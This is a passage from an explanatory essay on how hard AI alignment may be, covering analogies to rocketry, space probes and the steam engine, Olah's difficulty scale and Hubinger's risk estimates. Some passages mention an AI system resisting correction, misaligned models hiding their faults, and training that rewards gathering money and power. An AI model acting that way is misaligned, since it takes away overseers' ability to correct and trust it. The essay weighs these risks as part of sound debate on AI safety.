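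Pope also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what makes a good test of aiming. On the podcast, Yudkowsky proposed getting an AI system to copy a strawberry, cell by cell, without destroying the world. Pope replies that nobody could raise a child to care about copying one strawberry and nothing else. He argues that models learn most easily what their data contains, which includes many examples of people acting on human values but almost none of anyone duplicating strawberries. Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that figuring out how to aim AGI at all is harder than figuring out where to aim it. He treats aiming as a general skill that should work for any target. If Pope is right, developers could hit the target they want and still fail both the strawberry test and Soares's diamond test.

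In a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI staff member used the example of tigers to defend the claim that alignment is a small target. Natural selection made tigers hard for their prey to see, but many of those animals can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing prevented tigers from being bright orange. The staff member argued that training likewise affects only what developers measure, and that a great many different systems would pass the same tests, with a system that has the intended goal being just one possibility.

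A critic answered that the number of possibilities matters little, because training favours simple solutions. In the critic's view, someone arguing that alignment is hard has to show that the simplest system that passes the tests is one people wouldn't want. The staff member accepted that training has this tendency but doubted that it was strong enough to solve the problem.

The engineers who fitted a curve to three low rocket flights had the same difficulty. Infinitely many curves pass through three points, and the engineers sensibly chose a simple one, which worked at similar speeds but was badly wrong at the speed needed to reach the Moon. Counting the possible curves wouldn't have shown how likely this error was, and the curve's simplicity didn't prevent it. The critics have therefore refuted the argument from the size of the sky, but nobody has shown that training also produces the intended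 behavior in situations that developers haven't tested.

### Out of reach

The space probe appears again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares use it to illustrate the difference between before and after launch. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for as long as they like, but nobody can repair it by hand once it is in space.

Engineers have been able to fix some space probes after launch but not others. In 1982 controllers sent Viking 1, on the surface of Mars, a faulty command that disrupted the pointing of its antenna, and they never heard from it again. In 1991 Galileo's main antenna failed to open on the way to Jupiter. That probe still accepted instructions, so engineers rewrote its software to compress the data and used a much smaller antenna to send it. They achieved about 70% of the mission's scientific goals. An AI system that resisted correction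 would be more like Viking 1.

One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post about the Starship explosion objected that nothing in history had ever had to be perfect the first time. The James Webb Space Telescope nearly did. It had to unfold too far away for any crew to repair it, and NASA counted 344 parts or steps whose failure could each have ruined the mission. If each had been 99.9% reliable, the telescope would have had a 71% chance of working, compared with 97% if each had been 99.99% reliable. It worked, but it cost about $10 billion and was delayed by more than ten years.

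Webb's engineers knew what conditions the telescope would meet, and they had practised unfolding it on the ground. Their success shows that people can do unforgiving work if they have enough time and money and can rehearse properly. It doesn't settle whether AI developers can rehearse properly, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

One commenter pointed out that a company with only one launch could still test engines and smaller rockets. The same commenter argued that if alignment were as hard as launching a giant rocket successfully the first time, it would be costly but probably achievable. On this view, anyone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless must believe it is far harder than rocketry, and needs an argument other than the comparison with rockets to support that belief.

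Yudkowsky and Soares also have other arguments. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reviewer Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90% of the book. He disputed some steps of its reasoning but thought its conclusions had more than enough support without them. A reader who shares his view can set aside the comparison with a space probe and still be worried about AI.

### Steam engine or Apollo?

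In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might turn out to be. Its five marks are trivial, the steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is an unsolved question in mathematics about whether every problem whose answer a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Someone using the scale can spread their belief over several marks and revise it as evidence comes in, without first deciding that alignment is like a rocket.

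Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, applied the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, the problem is trivial or as hard as the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks Apollo is still possible, because people can still check most of what today's models do, and misaligned models are bad at hiding it. Models at this stage would probably behave well in either case. Someone might consider the steam engine and Apollo equally likely, and think that today's good behaviour had a 95% chance of appearing if alignment is easy and 80% if it is hard. Seeing that behaviour should then raise their confidence in the steam engine only from 50% to 54%.

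Hubinger also names the dangers that would make alignment hard, so he can check whether they appear. In early 2024, he estimated a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from models that became misaligned just by learning to predict text. He lowered this to 1–5% as models grew and it didn't happen. He had given 10–15% to training that accidentally brings out a malicious character. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, where a system does better by gathering money and power. He says developers have barely begun that kind of training, so the lack of failures from it so far is not reassuring.

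One commenter hoped that each aligned model could help align the next, slightly cleverer one. Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan but feared that the steps would get bigger, because AI capabilities grow exponentially. Another commenter replied that whether the steps get bigger depends on the unit. If the longest task a model can do goes from one hour to two and then to four, the second step is twice as large in hours, but both steps are a single doubling. To settle this, they would need a unit for how hard a model is to supervise, and nobody has one yet.

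*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even this level of difficulty could be deadly. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he left out the brakes, which no steam pump had needed, and allegedly crashed into a wall. AI developers might forget something equally simple and not survive to add it. Some readers answered that Olah's scale already allows for such dangers, while others thought it measured only the total effort required. The amount of work and the harm from a mistake are separate quantities, so a single scale can't show both.

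*How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) uses AI models to roughly estimate the amount of work, but the models disagreed widely about alignment.

| Field | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 1700–1900 |
| Rocketry, to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

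The essay places alignment between the steam engine and Apollo, and includes a guess that researchers have done 10–20% of the work. That implies a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years, less than a tenth of the effort behind Apollo. But the 10–20% is a personal judgement, and effort is a poor measure of progress. Rocketry had taken about 27,000 person-years by 1954. According to the essay, most informed people at that time would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away, but it happened fifteen years later.

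The table also shows that the marks on Olah's scale represent different kinds of difficulty. P versus NP has taken a tiny fraction of the work that Apollo did, but it is further along the scale because mathematicians are missing an idea, and hiring more people wouldn't be enough to find it. Soares's 2017 comparison with exploding rockets belongs near Apollo. The rocket alignment analogy belongs near P versus NP, even though it is also about rockets, because its point is that AI researchers are missing an idea too.

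Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky thinks alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible for human scientists to solve, given enough time and as many tries as they needed. Soares calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. Much of his pessimism comes from how few people work on the problems he considers central.

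If alignment is a problem like Apollo, which cost about $200 billion in today's money, governments and companies could afford to solve it. If it is more like P versus NP, extra money might achieve little, and the essay concludes that the only rational course would be to halt AGI development.
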